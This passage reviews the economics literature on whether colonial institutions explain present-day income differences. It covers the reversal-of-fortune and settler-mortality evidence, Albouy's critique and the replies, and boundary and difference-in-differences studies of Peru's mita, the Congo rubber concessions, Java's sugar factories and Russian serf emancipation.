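To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues used Britain's total industrial output as a measure of the opportunity to industrialize at each date. They asked whether former colonies with tighter limits on their rulers gained more industry as that opportunity grew. The regression controls for each country's average level of industry and for changes over time that affected all the countries. The coefficient on the product of limits and opportunity is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.026.

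Between 1800 and 1913, the United States and India differed by about 6 points, on average, in constraint on the executive, and Britain's index of industrial output rose by 99 points, from 16 to 115. The estimate implies that industrial output per person should have risen by 0.132 × 6 × 99 ≈ 78 points more in the United States than in India. This is nearly two-thirds of the actual difference of 121 points, as output per person rose from 9 to 126 in the United States and fell from 6 to 2 in India.

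This result is less precise than it sounds. The industrial data cover only eight countries (Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States), and half of them are neo-Europes. Acemoglu and colleagues also gave every country still under colonial rule the lowest possible score for limits on its rulers. Dropping those observations leaves the coefficient at 0.160 but increases the standard error to 0.048. Any other trait that set the neo-Europes apart and helped them industrialize could produce much the same result.

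Acemoglu and colleagues argue against geographic explanations of the reversal. One such explanation is that the advantage shifted away from the equator because heavy plows, crop rotation, wheat and cattle did more for temperate lands than for the tropics. They reply that European farming methods reached the colonies between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, too early to explain a reversal that came with industry. They also found no sign that access to the sea or the presence of coal accounts for it. However, their coal variable records only whether a country has produced any since 1800, not how much coal there was, what it cost or how far away it was, all of which would matter a great deal to a factory owner.

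### Does the result depend on four countries?

Dropping the neo-Europes cuts the urbanization slope from −0.078 to −0.046, with a standard error of 0.026, so the data are compatible with no relationship. If there were none, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 7 percent of the time, and economists usually want that figure below 5 percent.

The result also depends on whose estimates of medieval and early modern towns one believes. Without the neo-Europes, Bairoch's figures alone give −0.089 (standard error 0.033), which would be fairly strong evidence of a reversal, while the historian Gilbert Eggimann's alone give −0.022 (standard error 0.018), which is hardly any evidence.

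The usual standard errors are also too small because some values are repeated. Seven Central American countries, for example, count as seven observations although they share one estimate for 1500. Acemoglu and colleagues addressed this by comparing fourteen civilizations instead of 41 countries, and got a slope of −0.117 with a standard error of 0.052. The slope is still more than two standard errors from zero, but four of the fourteen civilizations represent the future neo-Europes, so those places have even more influence here than in the main regression.

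Population density is better evidence for the reversal. Without the neo-Europes, its slope shrinks only from −0.38 to −0.32 and is still more than five standard errors from zero. If the density figures are right, the reversal extends well beyond those four unusual countries.

*The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010), a London School of Economics paper, disputes those figures. It argues that the original measure doesn't properly capture how many people lived on arable land, and that the relationship is no longer robust with better data. A different urbanization series that covers more places has a positive but statistically insignificant relationship with modern income. The paper concludes that a reversal happened, at best, only in the neo-Europes.

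Acemoglu and colleagues had already tried a different land measure, dividing the population in 1500 by each country's arable land in 1995. This gave a slope of −0.41, slightly steeper than the original. They also halved the population estimates for Africa and still got a slope of −0.32. So the density result holds under some changes to the data but not others, and outside the neo-Europes the evidence is too weak to rely on heavily.

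### Did the people become poor, or only the places?

The reversal concerns territories. Much of the native population of North America and Australia did not survive colonization, and the people who became rich there were largely newcomers and their descendants. In *Persistence of Fortune*, Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014) therefore followed people instead of places.

They used a table that estimates where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. If half of a country's ancestors came from a place where 10 percent of people lived in towns and half from a place with no towns, its adjusted figure is 5 percent. The adjusted figure for the United States therefore reflects the towns of Britain, the source of about 18.5 percent of its ancestry, and those of many other places.

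The reversal disappears with this adjustment. People descended from societies that were more developed in 1500 tend to live in richer countries today. Chanda and colleagues found the same pattern with three other measures of early development: how long a people had farmed, how long it had lived under states, and how advanced its technology was. After allowing for latitude, each extra thousand years of farming among the ancestors of a former colony's population goes with about 38 percent more income in 2009. For these three measures, there is no clear reversal even when comparing territories rather than peoples and their descendants.

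The evidence for persistence also has weak points. Without the neo-Europes and the city-states, ancestry-adjusted population density hardly predicts income after allowing for latitude (the slope is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.09). The link between years of farming and income survives most versions of the same test, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on a few rich countries, but it's strongest for measures the 2002 paper didn't use.

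Another of their results is harder for the theory of extraction to explain. Among 37 former colonies that received few immigrants, the slope on unadjusted log density is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.07, so there is no reversal in this group. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect a weaker relationship here, since the group leaves out most of the places where settlers demanded rights. But they also argue that a dense population made extraction more profitable. If extraction had done much lasting damage, the densest of these 37 countries should be somewhat poorer than the others, and they aren't. The reversal seems to depend much more on where newcomers settled than on how many people there were to exploit elsewhere.

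Evidence from within countries raises a similar doubt. *The Persistence of (Subnational) Fortune* (2013) finds that economic activity in the Americas has tended to stay in the same regions of each country for the last five hundred years. This is compatible with a reversal between countries, because bad national institutions can make a whole country fall behind while its old centers remain its richest areas. But it fits less well with the idea that dense population usually made the crowded areas themselves poor.

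Chanda and colleagues favor the view that the newcomers brought human capital, meaning education and skills, more than institutions. Among 64 former colonies, the length of time a population's ancestors had farmed accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in years of schooling, but only 9 percent of the variation in protection from expropriation. This difference is suggestive at best, because protection from expropriation is harder to measure than years of schooling, and measurement errors weaken a correlation.

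Acemoglu and colleagues had already suggested that poor education may be one of the ways in which extraction delayed industry, since extractive societies often left most people without schooling. In an earlier, longer version of their study, they also found that the reversal was unrelated to the present racial composition of the colonies, which is evidence against the idea that Europeans made places rich simply by being there. The ancestry argument is broader, though, because in it ancestors from China count as much as ancestors from England. Colonies with many settlers tended to get both schools and secure property, so it is hard to tell from comparisons between countries which of the two mattered more.

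### Or was it land and trade?

In *The 'Reversal of Fortune'*, Francis (2021) explains the reversal with little reference to institutions. Countries with few people in 1500 had a lot of land per person, and in the nineteenth century that land became far more valuable. Australia, for example, had been too far from its customers to export most of what it could grow. When shipping became cheaper, Europeans came to work the land, sold its products abroad and made Australia one of the richest countries in the world.

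Egypt was crowded and had little new land to farm. Its peasants had earned money from handicrafts in the slack seasons, but cheap factory goods, especially textiles, undercut their work. More and more people then had to find work on roughly the same amount of land. Francis concludes that population density in 1500 predicts poverty today because it measures a shortage of land.

The main regressions can't distinguish this account from the institutional one. When Acemoglu and colleagues separated density into population and arable land, they found that a larger population in 1500 goes with lower income today (a slope of −0.34) and more arable land with higher income (0.26). They took this as support for using density, but it's also what Francis would predict. India's loss of industry in the nineteenth century also fits both accounts.

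The growth of the United States fits Francis's account less well. According to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico were all richer than the United States in 1700 but had fallen behind it by 1820, before steamships crossed the Atlantic regularly. Between 1840 and 1900, American farm output per person grew by about 30 percent, while manufacturing output per person more than quadrupled. Most of this growth came from factories, though abundant land may have helped attract and feed the workers.

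Brazil was almost as sparsely populated as the United States in 1500, with 0.12 people per square kilometer of arable land against 0.09. It had plenty of land and could sell its crops overseas, but its planters relied on enslaved workers, and it had no industrial takeoff like those of the neo-Europes. This suggests that land and trade weren't enough to produce one, though much of Brazil is tropical, so geography could also explain the difference. Brazil is also an exception to the rule that sparsely populated places got good institutions.

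## Does secure property cause prosperity, or only go with it?

Brazil and the neo-Europes differed in climate, settlers, schooling and law, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Secure property might also be a result of wealth, since rich countries can better afford good courts. If this effect is strong, the correlation between secure property and income overstates how much better protection would raise a poor country's income.

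### How can economists separate cause from correlation?

One method uses an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. For example, a government might want to know whether land titles raise harvests. Farmers who have titles may already have been richer, so comparing them with farmers without titles could mislead. Instead, the government chooses villages by lottery and offers titles to the farmers there. Suppose the share of farmers with titles ends up 40 percentage points higher in the chosen villages, and the average harvest is 8 sacks larger. If the lottery affected harvests only through titles, each extra title raised its owner's harvest by 8/0.4 = 20 sacks on average.

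This can go wrong in two ways. The officials might also have repaired the roads in the chosen villages, so some of the 8 sacks would be due to better roads. Or so few farmers might have accepted the offer that the lottery raised the share with titles by only 1 percentage point, give or take 2. The calculation would then divide by a number that could be zero, and the answer could be almost anything. Economists call such a lottery a weak instrument.

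Economists can't randomly assign institutions to countries, so they look for historical accidents that did something similar. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson proposed the death rates that European settlers could expect in different colonies as one such accident. They argued that Europeans settled where they were likely to survive and demanded good institutions there, which lasted. Where many newcomers died, colonizers were more likely to set up extractive institutions, which also lasted.

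### From settlers' deaths to present incomes

Europeans knew which places were deadly. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 1792–93, 72 percent of its European settlers died. The Pilgrims chose North America over Guyana because of Guyana's high death rate. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too unhealthy even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

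Many early settlers in Australia were former convicts, and most of the land belonged to their former jailers. The settlers demanded jury trials, elections and freedom from arbitrary arrest, and Britain eventually granted these demands. Acemoglu adds that European settlers were in a good position to resist because they could often move to open land, and because colonial rulers were less likely to treat them as harshly as they treated native people.

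The benefits settlers won did not always extend to others. In Kenya, the colonial government supported the prices that European cereal farmers received. In Ghana, which had no comparable group of settlers, the colonial government held down the price that African farmers received for their cocoa.

The argument also depends on colonial institutions having shaped present ones. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that limits on government are hard to create, so an elite that inherits an extractive state may prefer to keep it. A small elite has more reason to do so, because each member gets a larger share of what the state extracts. Guatemala brought back forced labor after independence to supply its coffee estates with workers, and kept it until 1945.

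To measure the first step, they mostly used the historian Philip Curtin's figures for soldiers who died of disease, and filled gaps in Latin America with records of bishops' deaths. The rates are annual deaths per 1,000 men, assuming each man who dies is replaced, so a bad epidemic can push the rate above 1,000. The table shows how closely each step is related to the next, with standard errors in parentheses.

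| Relationship | Slope | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Log settler mortality and the European share of the population in 1900 | −0.11 (0.02) | 31% |
| European share in 1900 and constraint on the executive in 1900 | 5.50 (0.73) | 46% |
| Constraint on the executive in 1900 and protection from expropriation in 1985–95 | 0.32 (0.08) | 20% |
| Log settler mortality and protection from expropriation in 1985–95 | −0.61 (0.13) | 27% |

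A colony with ten times the death rate had a European share of the population about 25 percentage points lower in 1900. It also scores about 1.4 points lower today on the 0–10 rating of protection from expropriation.

Each step has the expected sign, but together they account for only part of the overall relationship. Multiplying the first three slopes gives −0.19, less than a third of the −0.61 in the last row. Crude measures of the middle steps may explain the gap, since colonies again automatically get the lowest score for constraint on the executive. Settler mortality may also have affected present institutions by other routes.

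### How much richer does secure property make a country?

In an ordinary regression on the main sample of 64 former colonies, one more point of protection from expropriation goes with 0.52 higher log income per head in 1995 (standard error 0.06). With settler mortality as the instrument, the slope rises to 0.94 (standard error 0.16).

Nigeria scored 5.55 for protection and Chile 7.82. The ordinary slope predicts that this difference makes Chile about 3.3 times as rich as Nigeria, and the instrumented slope predicts about 8.4 times. The paper calls the instrumented prediction "7-fold" because it counts only Chile's income beyond Nigeria's. Chile was actually about 12.5 times as rich. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the instrumented prediction as an upper limit, because some of the difference between the two scores may be error.

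The instrumented slope is much higher than the ordinary one, which is odd because reverse causation should make the ordinary slope too steep. Acemoglu and colleagues think measurement error flattens the ordinary slope by more than reverse causation steepens it, since the rating captures only part of the institutions that matter. As a check, they used constraint on the executive, a second imperfect measure of institutions, as the instrument. This corrects for random error in the rating but not for reverse causation, and it gave a slope of 0.87, nearly the same as with settler mortality.

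However, the instrumented slope would also be too high if settler mortality was related to income in some other way, as with the road repairs in the land title example. The obvious possibility is disease itself, since malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics and both might also make a country poor.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that these diseases were far less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British soldiers in Britain. British soldiers in the same two places died at rates of 70 to 170. Malaria still killed many local children, and Sachs and others argue that it lowers output through illness and lost work. Allowing for how widespread malaria was in 1994 reduces the slope to 0.69 (standard error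 0.25). This may overcorrect, because countries with bad governments are worse at getting rid of malaria.

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" also tries replacing settler mortality with a record of which countries had yellow fever before 1900. The disease has since mostly disappeared, so it should have little direct effect on incomes now. With this substitute, the slope was 0.91 (standard error 0.24).

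Unlike the reversal of fortune, this result doesn't depend on the neo-Europes. Without them the slope is 1.28, though the standard error rises to 0.36. Without African countries, however, the slope falls to 0.58 (standard error 0.10), close to the ordinary estimate, and among African countries alone there is no statistically significant effect. The large estimate therefore comes mostly from the contrast between Africa and the rest of the sample.

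In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu repeated the exercise with the World Bank's Rule of Law index and incomes from 2019–2023. Among former colonies, a one-unit increase in log settler mortality goes with an index score 0.41 points lower and log income 0.61 lower. Dividing the second number by the first gives an instrumented slope of about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.22. By that estimate, one more point on the index would make a country about 4.5 times as rich, compared with 2.5 times in the ordinary worldwide comparison.

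The new estimate shows that the pattern has lasted another quarter-century and doesn't depend on one company's ratings of expropriation risk. But it uses the same mortality figures as the 2001 paper, so any error in those figures affects both estimates. Acemoglu also warns against reading too much into how well the line fits. Settler mortality accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the index, so at most that much of the difference in present institutions would have colonial origins.

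### Are the death rates reliable?

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argued that the mortality figures can't support these conclusions. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues gave the other 36 a rate from a place they judged to have similar diseases.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues used death rates from French campaigns in western Mali for six other countries, including Angola and Uganda, which are thousands of miles away. They based the figures for 16 Latin American countries on 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico. As a result, Chile and Argentina appear more than four times as deadly as the United States. Hong Kong's low rate of 14.9 came from a force fighting 1,200 miles away in northern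 China, while British soldiers in Hong Kong from 1842 to 1845 died at a rate of 285.

Albouy's other main objection is that the data mix death rates for soldiers on campaign with death rates for soldiers in barracks. Troops on the march had worse water, food and shelter, and more of them died of disease even without fighting. Malta has a barracks rate of 16.3, while nearby Tunisia has a campaign rate of 63. According to Albouy, most of the deaths counted in the North African rates were from typhoid and other digestive diseases, which had little to do with the tropics.

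Albouy found that campaign rates come more often from countries that are now poor and have low scores for protection, while the United States and Canada have barracks rates. Mixing the two kinds of rate in this way could produce a link between settler mortality and bad institutions even if none existed. A few African rates also come from laborers whom colonial employers had forced to move, and these are the highest rates on record for those workers, not the average.

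The next table shows how Albouy's corrections for these problems affect the slope of protection on log settler mortality. The standard errors allow for countries that share a mortality rate.

| Sample | Slope |
|---|---|
| All 64 countries | −0.61 (0.17) |
| The 28 countries with their own rates | −0.59 (0.19) |
| All 64, allowing for campaign and laborer rates | −0.45 (0.18) |
| The 28, allowing for campaign and laborer rates | −0.35 (0.22) |

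Neither correction alone removes the relationship, but with both, the data are compatible with no relationship. The results weaken further when Albouy also controls for geography. Among the 28 countries, for instance, adding distance from the equator reduces the slope from −0.59 to −0.42, with a standard error of 0.22. Settler mortality then becomes a weak instrument, and the range of plausible effects on income is often infinite.

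In a reply again titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected to discarding more than half of the sample. Nineteenth-century armies, doctors and life insurers collected extensive information on where Europeans died. When the three economists replaced the bishops' records with figures from British naval stations, they got a slope of −0.54 or −0.58, depending on the method. An earlier version, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2011), went through the other disputed countries and found support for the general pattern in medical and insurance records.

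They also showed that Albouy's results for the smaller sample depend heavily on Gambia. It has a death rate of 1,470 and a protection score of 8.27, higher than Chile's, despite an attempted coup in 1981 and a successful one in 1994. Without Gambia, the estimates from the other 27 countries are similar to the original ones.

Another approach is to treat every death rate above 250 as 250, a leading nineteenth-century authority's estimate for West Africa. Few people would settle where a quarter of them could expect to die each year, so a higher rate would hardly affect their decision. With this cap, the slope for all 64 countries steepens to −0.94 (0.18), and the estimated effect of protection on log income is 0.82, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 1.19. Albouy objects that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa.

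On the campaign rates, Acemoglu and colleagues reply that soldiers on most colonial campaigns did much the same things as at other times, including marching and living at close quarters. They also accuse Albouy of labeling the rates inconsistently. For example, he counted New Zealand's rate as a barracks rate, although Curtin wrote of "heavy campaigning" there. Relabeling just New Zealand and Hong Kong makes the estimates noticeably more precise. Albouy had already tried calling Hong Kong's rate a campaign rate, and found that this made little difference once he also converted it to a full year.

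The reply is persuasive about the broad pattern, since West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand, whichever soldiers one counts. It is less persuasive about the differences between countries such as Angola and Nigeria, or Argentina and the United States. The smaller sample isn't strong evidence for either side if removing one of its 28 countries can restore the result.

Other economists remain divided. Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, surveyed 352 experts, mostly economists who had cited one of the papers in the dispute or related work. After reading neutral summaries, 38 percent of those who gave a verdict leaned toward Acemoglu and colleagues, 51 percent toward Albouy, and 11 percent were neutral. They ran the survey in spring 2024, before the Nobel award could influence the answers.

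Yet nearly all the economists agreed that institutions matter for development. They were much more divided on whether settler mortality shaped institutions as the 2001 paper claims. Many economists evidently have reasons other than the settler mortality evidence for believing that institutions matter.

The split is only a rough guide to expert opinion, because about one in ten of the people invited by name took part. Respondents rated their familiarity with the original paper at 74 out of 100 on average, but with Albouy's comment at only 42, so some probably relied on the summaries. The 2025 version of the study suggested that more accomplished researchers tended to side with Albouy, but Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern in a revised version. Researchers who had published in the top five journals were less convinced by Acemoglu and colleagues, but those with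 more citations were less convinced by Albouy.

### Did settlers bring institutions or schooling?

Even perfectly accurate data on settler deaths wouldn't show whether the settlers' laws or their schooling mattered more. Edward Glaeser and colleagues made the case for schooling in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), ten years before Chanda and colleagues did. Places where more settlers survived could have become rich because the settlers were educated, even if property rights had no effect. Albouy makes a similar point about the neo-Europes, where he says Europeans "imported their entire civilization".

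Glaeser and colleagues found that schooling explains present income better than limits on rulers do when both are in the same regression. They also criticized the usual measures of institutions for often recording how a government behaves rather than what it is unable to do. In the 2001 data, Singapore and Australia both score 9.32 for protection from expropriation, although one party has governed Singapore since independence. A high score may therefore mean only that the current rulers have chosen not to take people's property.

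The 2001 paper gives a partial answer by controlling for the share of the population that was of European descent in 1975. The slope is then 0.96 (0.28), and the European share itself has no clear effect. This is evidence against a direct benefit from having more Europeans, but ancestry is a poor measure of schooling, because a country with few Europeans could still have good schools that Europeans founded.

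Acemoglu and colleagues also used the European share in 1900 as the instrument, then checked whether settler mortality had any further effect on income, and detected none. But this test can't rule out the schooling explanation, because the European share would reflect the settlers' education as well as their laws. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that such tests can miss a problem that all the instruments share.

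In *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson tried to separate the effect of institutions from that of schooling. They used the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century to isolate differences in schooling, since missionaries often founded schools for reasons unrelated to a colony's economic prospects. The estimated benefit of schooling fell to roughly the level implied by studies of individual wages, while the effect of institutions remained large. However, their estimates still relied partly on settler mortality to isolate institutions, and missionaries may have changed more than schooling.

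Acemoglu's Nobel lecture also gives evidence from total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labor, skill and equipment. He estimates that one more point on the Rule of Law index raises the log of this measure by 0.63 (0.11), making a country nearly twice as productive. The measure already accounts for the usual contribution of schooling to output. So if schooling explains the result, it must do more than make each educated worker more productive, perhaps by helping other people learn or by improving government.

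Schooling and secure property may also be hard to separate because each encourages the other. Parents have more reason to educate a child who will be able to keep what she earns, and educated people may be better at resisting a ruler who wants to take their earnings. If so, it may be hard to say which of the two made the neo-Europes rich.

### Are neighboring countries separate evidence?

Even countries that don't share a figure may not be separate pieces of evidence, because neighbors tend to have similar climates, histories and incomes. If rainfall increases steadily from north to south, anything else that changes steadily in the same direction will match it closely, even if neither affects the other. With 64 countries, the match could look very unlikely to be due to chance, though there may be only a handful of separate regions to compare.

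Timothy Conley and Morgan Kelly warn in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2025) that this problem affects many studies that trace present differences to the distant past. In an earlier paper with the same title, Kelly (2019) examined 27 such studies from leading journals. He replaced their historical variables with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted the modern outcomes better than the original variables did.

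Settler mortality varies by region, with very high rates across West Africa and low ones in the neo-Europes. Allowing for countries that share a death rate raises the standard error of the slope of protection on mortality from 0.13 to 0.17. That correction groups Angola with Uganda because they share a rate, but still treats nearby Ghana and Nigeria as independent because their rates differ. The true uncertainty is probably larger than either standard error suggests. Institutions may still have an effect, but the estimates of 0.94 and 1.5 deserve much less confidence than their standard errors imply.

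### Protection from whom?

"Secure property" can mean that a ruler won't seize a merchant's warehouse, or that a court will make the merchant's customers pay their debts. In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Acemoglu and Johnson tried to separate the rules for contracts between private citizens from protection against the state and powerful elites.

They needed two instruments, one for each kind of institution. They used the legal tradition a colony inherited as the instrument for contract rules. Countries with French-style law tend to have slower and more formal court procedures than those with English-style law, even for something as simple as collecting on a bounced check. They used either settler mortality or population density in 1500 as the instrument for protection against rulers and elites. Legal tradition predicted the formality of court procedures, while settler mortality and population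 density predicted how far a country limits its rulers.

Countries with stronger protection against the state and elites had higher incomes, more investment and more lending to private businesses. Once Acemoglu and Johnson accounted for this protection, more cumbersome contract rules had little clear effect on any of the three, though they seemed to go with smaller stock markets.

The disputes over settler mortality apply here too, and population density in 1500 is also a questionable measure because it may reflect a shortage of land. Procedures for collecting a small debt may also be a poor guide to how well courts handle the complicated contracts large manufacturers need. So the result is stronger evidence that protection from the powerful matters than it is that contract law doesn't matter.

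Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can often find ways around bad contract law. A merchant who distrusts the courts can ask for payment in advance, charge more for credit or deal only with people he knows. He has far fewer ways to protect himself from a ruler who controls the courts and the police.

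## What do comparisons within countries show?

Two villages a few miles apart usually share a national government, a legal code and a climate. If a colonial ruler forced people from one to work in mines and left the other alone, an income gap between the villages today is much easier to interpret than a gap between Peru and Canada. Economists have found several such cases by tracing old boundaries on modern maps. Others have followed the same places over time to see what changed when forced labor ended or farmers became more secure on their land.

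### How does a boundary comparison work?

Suppose the soil in a region gradually improves toward the east, raising incomes by $100 every 10 kilometers. An old boundary runs from north to south. Villages 10 kilometers west of it have an average income of $1,000, and villages 10 kilometers east of it have $1,500. They are 20 kilometers apart, so the soil accounts for $200 of the gap. The other $300 is a jump at the boundary. Economists call this way of measuring the jump regression discontinuity, and they attribute the jump to whatever the ruler did differently on the two sides.

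Attributing an income gap at a boundary to institutions is reasonable only if everything else that affects income changes gradually across it. That isn't true of a boundary that follows a cliff or the edge of an ethnic group's territory. If the most enterprising villagers escaped across the line, the gap also partly reflects who lives where. The result can also depend on how the researcher draws the gradual trend. A straight line can make a steep but smooth slope look like a jump, while a very flexible curve can hide a real one.

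Even a perfect comparison measures only the difference between the two sides. If forced labor made the whole country poorer, for example by keeping a bad government in power, people on both sides lost income, and the comparison does not measure that shared loss.

### Forced labor in Peru and the Congo

From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send one-seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system was called the mita. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's boundary in southern Peru.

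Spanish officials chose communities close to the mines and high in the mountains, because they believed that only highlanders could survive hard labor above 4,000 meters. Much of the boundary therefore follows the steep edge of the Andes. Dell left that part out and studied a stretch that cuts across the mountains, where the land is equally high on both sides. She also left out Cusco, the old Inca capital. Including it would have made the gap larger. Dell also compared the tribute that officials thought each district could afford in 1572, just before the mita began, and found it was almost the same on both sides.

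In 2001, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25 percent less than those across the boundary. The estimate ranges from 19 to 29 percent, depending on how Dell adjusted for location and how far from the boundary she looked. Dell also used height records for more than 100,000 schoolchildren within 50 kilometers of the boundary. About 40 percent of children in the region were stunted, meaning very short for their age, and the mita appears to have raised the rate by about 6 percentage points.

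Dell traces the gap to land ownership and roads. The Crown discouraged haciendas, large estates with attached workers, in mita districts because their owners competed with the mines for labor. By 1689 a mita district had about 11 fewer haciendas than it would otherwise have had. After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding, which had been the norm in mita districts, without giving peasants titles they could enforce. Outsiders seized much of their land, and rebellions and banditry followed. Hacienda owners outside the mita boundary had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied successfully for roads. Paved roads now reach 40 percent of the districts outside and 18 percent of those inside, where farmers are also less likely to sell any of their crops.

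So the richer side of the boundary didn't have inclusive institutions. Its peasants lived under landlords who had no particular wish to enrich them but protected them from a state that took even more. Dell doubts that Peru's poor would have been better off with fewer large landowners, since the state offered small farmers so little protection. Her results are good evidence that forced labor and insecure land do lasting harm. They are much weaker evidence about the benefits of secure property for everyone, because neither side had it.

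The Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, is a shorter and more violent case. In 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the right to extract rubber from two river basins. The companies required each man to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took ten days out of fourteen in the forest. Armed sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who missed the quota. By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the wild rubber, and they left the next year.

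*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) used surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living within 100 kilometers of the old borders. People just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in a region where the average was about five. They scored about 23 percent (26 log points) lower on an index of household possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age.

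Leopold's officials drew these borders when Europeans knew little about the interior, so they probably did not base them on local wealth. But the borders follow river basins, which might themselves contribute to the gaps. To check this, Lowes and Montero made the same comparison at the edges of the country's other major basins, and the gaps there were usually smaller.

Rubber collection needed little equipment or training, and the rivers provided transport, so the companies had no reason to build roads or schools. But they killed or replaced village chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old concession border whose residents have ancestors from both sides. Chiefs in ancestral villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs in those outside. They also did less to maintain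 roads and schools.

People with ancestors from the concessions were more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to depend on each other when their chiefs couldn't protect them, and that this reliance may now help bad chiefs stay in power because people ask less of them. In Gemena, the children of migrants from inside and outside the concessions do about equally well. This suggests that much of the damage lies in the villages and how they are run, since people who leave seem to escape it.

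### Why are places near Java's old sugar factories richer?

The Dutch also used force on a huge scale in Java, in what is now Indonesia. Under the Cultivation System, from the early 1830s through the 1870s, they made villagers grow sugar cane and work in 94 sugar factories. At its peak, the system supplied more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue. If extraction always left places poorer, the areas around these factories should be poor today.

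Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, found that areas near old colonial sugar factories are richer. Households within a few kilometers of an old factory consume about 10 percent more per person than those more than 10 kilometers away. The share of men working in agriculture is about 18 percentage points lower near the factories, and more men work in manufacturing and shops. Dell and Olken concentrated on sites with no modern sugar factory nearby, so factories still running today don't explain the difference.

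A factory needed a river to drive its machinery, flat land for cane and enough distance from the next factory. Many places along the same rivers would have been equally suitable, but once the Dutch had built one factory, they couldn't put another beside it. Dell and Olken therefore created 1,000 imaginary maps, moving the factories up or down the rivers to other suitable sites. The areas around the imaginary factories mostly lack the prosperity found around the real ones, which suggests that good land or rivers don't explain it.

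Dell and Olken also compared villages around each factory that the Dutch required to grow cane with villages just beyond them that had no such requirement. People in the cane-growing villages are no poorer today than those just outside, and they are better educated. The cane-growing villages also have 10 to 15 percent more publicly owned land, because village heads brought land under their control to meet Dutch demands. Dell and Olken suggest that income from this land may have helped pay for schools.

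The main difference from Peru and the Congo is what the colonizers had to build. Raw cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to process it nearby and then move the sugar to ports. They built factories, roads and railways in a countryside that had almost none. In Peru, the mita took workers to distant mines, and in the Congo, the rubber companies only needed to cut and dry their product before shipping it. The Dutch factories sold their low-grade sugar locally, which attracted other food businesses, and some of these businesses stayed after the sugar industry collapsed in the Great Depression. By 1980, villages near the old factories were also more likely to have electricity and a high school.

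This is evidence against the idea that extraction always leaves a place poorer. But it doesn't show that the Javanese gained from Dutch force, since both kinds of village were under Dutch rule and most of the people who benefit now are not those who suffered. It also doesn't show that sugar needed forced labor. While the system lasted, the Dutch barred Europeans from setting up private sugar factories, and after they phased it out in the 1880s, the industry grew quickly under private ownership. A free sugar industry might have left much the same roads and factories, perhaps later. Dell and Olken doubt that one would have started in the 1830s, when Java had little capital and most landless peasants were tied to landowning households.

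### What happened when Russia freed its serfs?

Russia's abolition of serfdom in 1861 shows what happened within a few decades of ending forced labor, whereas boundary comparisons show the effects of forced labor after a century or more. Serfs were peasants who were bound to a landlord's estate and owed him labor or payments. Some provinces had relied mostly on serfs and others mostly on free peasants, so economists can compare how the two groups of provinces changed after abolition.

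This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose grain yields rose by 10 percent in provinces where most peasants were already free, and by 25 percent where most had been serfs. The estimated effect of emancipation would be the extra 15 percentage points. Permanent differences between provinces, such as better soil, cancel out. The method assumes that yields would have changed by the same percentage in both groups if serfdom had continued.

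Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, found that Russian provinces with many serfs lagged behind before emancipation and partly caught up afterward. Farm productivity, peasants' living standards and industry all improved. In a working version of the study, they calculated that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer in 1913 if the government had freed the serfs in 1820.

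A 50 percent gain would take only about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over 93 years, so it isn't absurd. But the estimate holds only if emancipation would have worked about as well in 1820 as it did in 1861, when railways were beginning to give farmers and factories better access to markets. The partial catch-up is therefore firmer evidence than the 50 percent estimate.

Farms probably improved quickly because serfs had been holding back. A landlord who saw a family bring in a large harvest could demand more from it the next year, so the family was better off producing less than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is a form of hold-up, and it mostly ended when landlords lost the power to raise their demands.

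However, emancipation didn't give most peasants secure land of their own. The reform put land under the control of village communes, and some of these periodically redistributed plots among households, so a family that improved its soil might lose it to a neighbor. Productivity grew more slowly in the communes that redistributed land, so even free workers seem to have invested less when they might lose the land they improved.

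### Was American slavery productive?

Economic historians now broadly agree that slavery in the United States was profitable for slaveholders. Whether it made the economy as a whole more productive depends largely on whether one counts the losses that enslaved people suffered.

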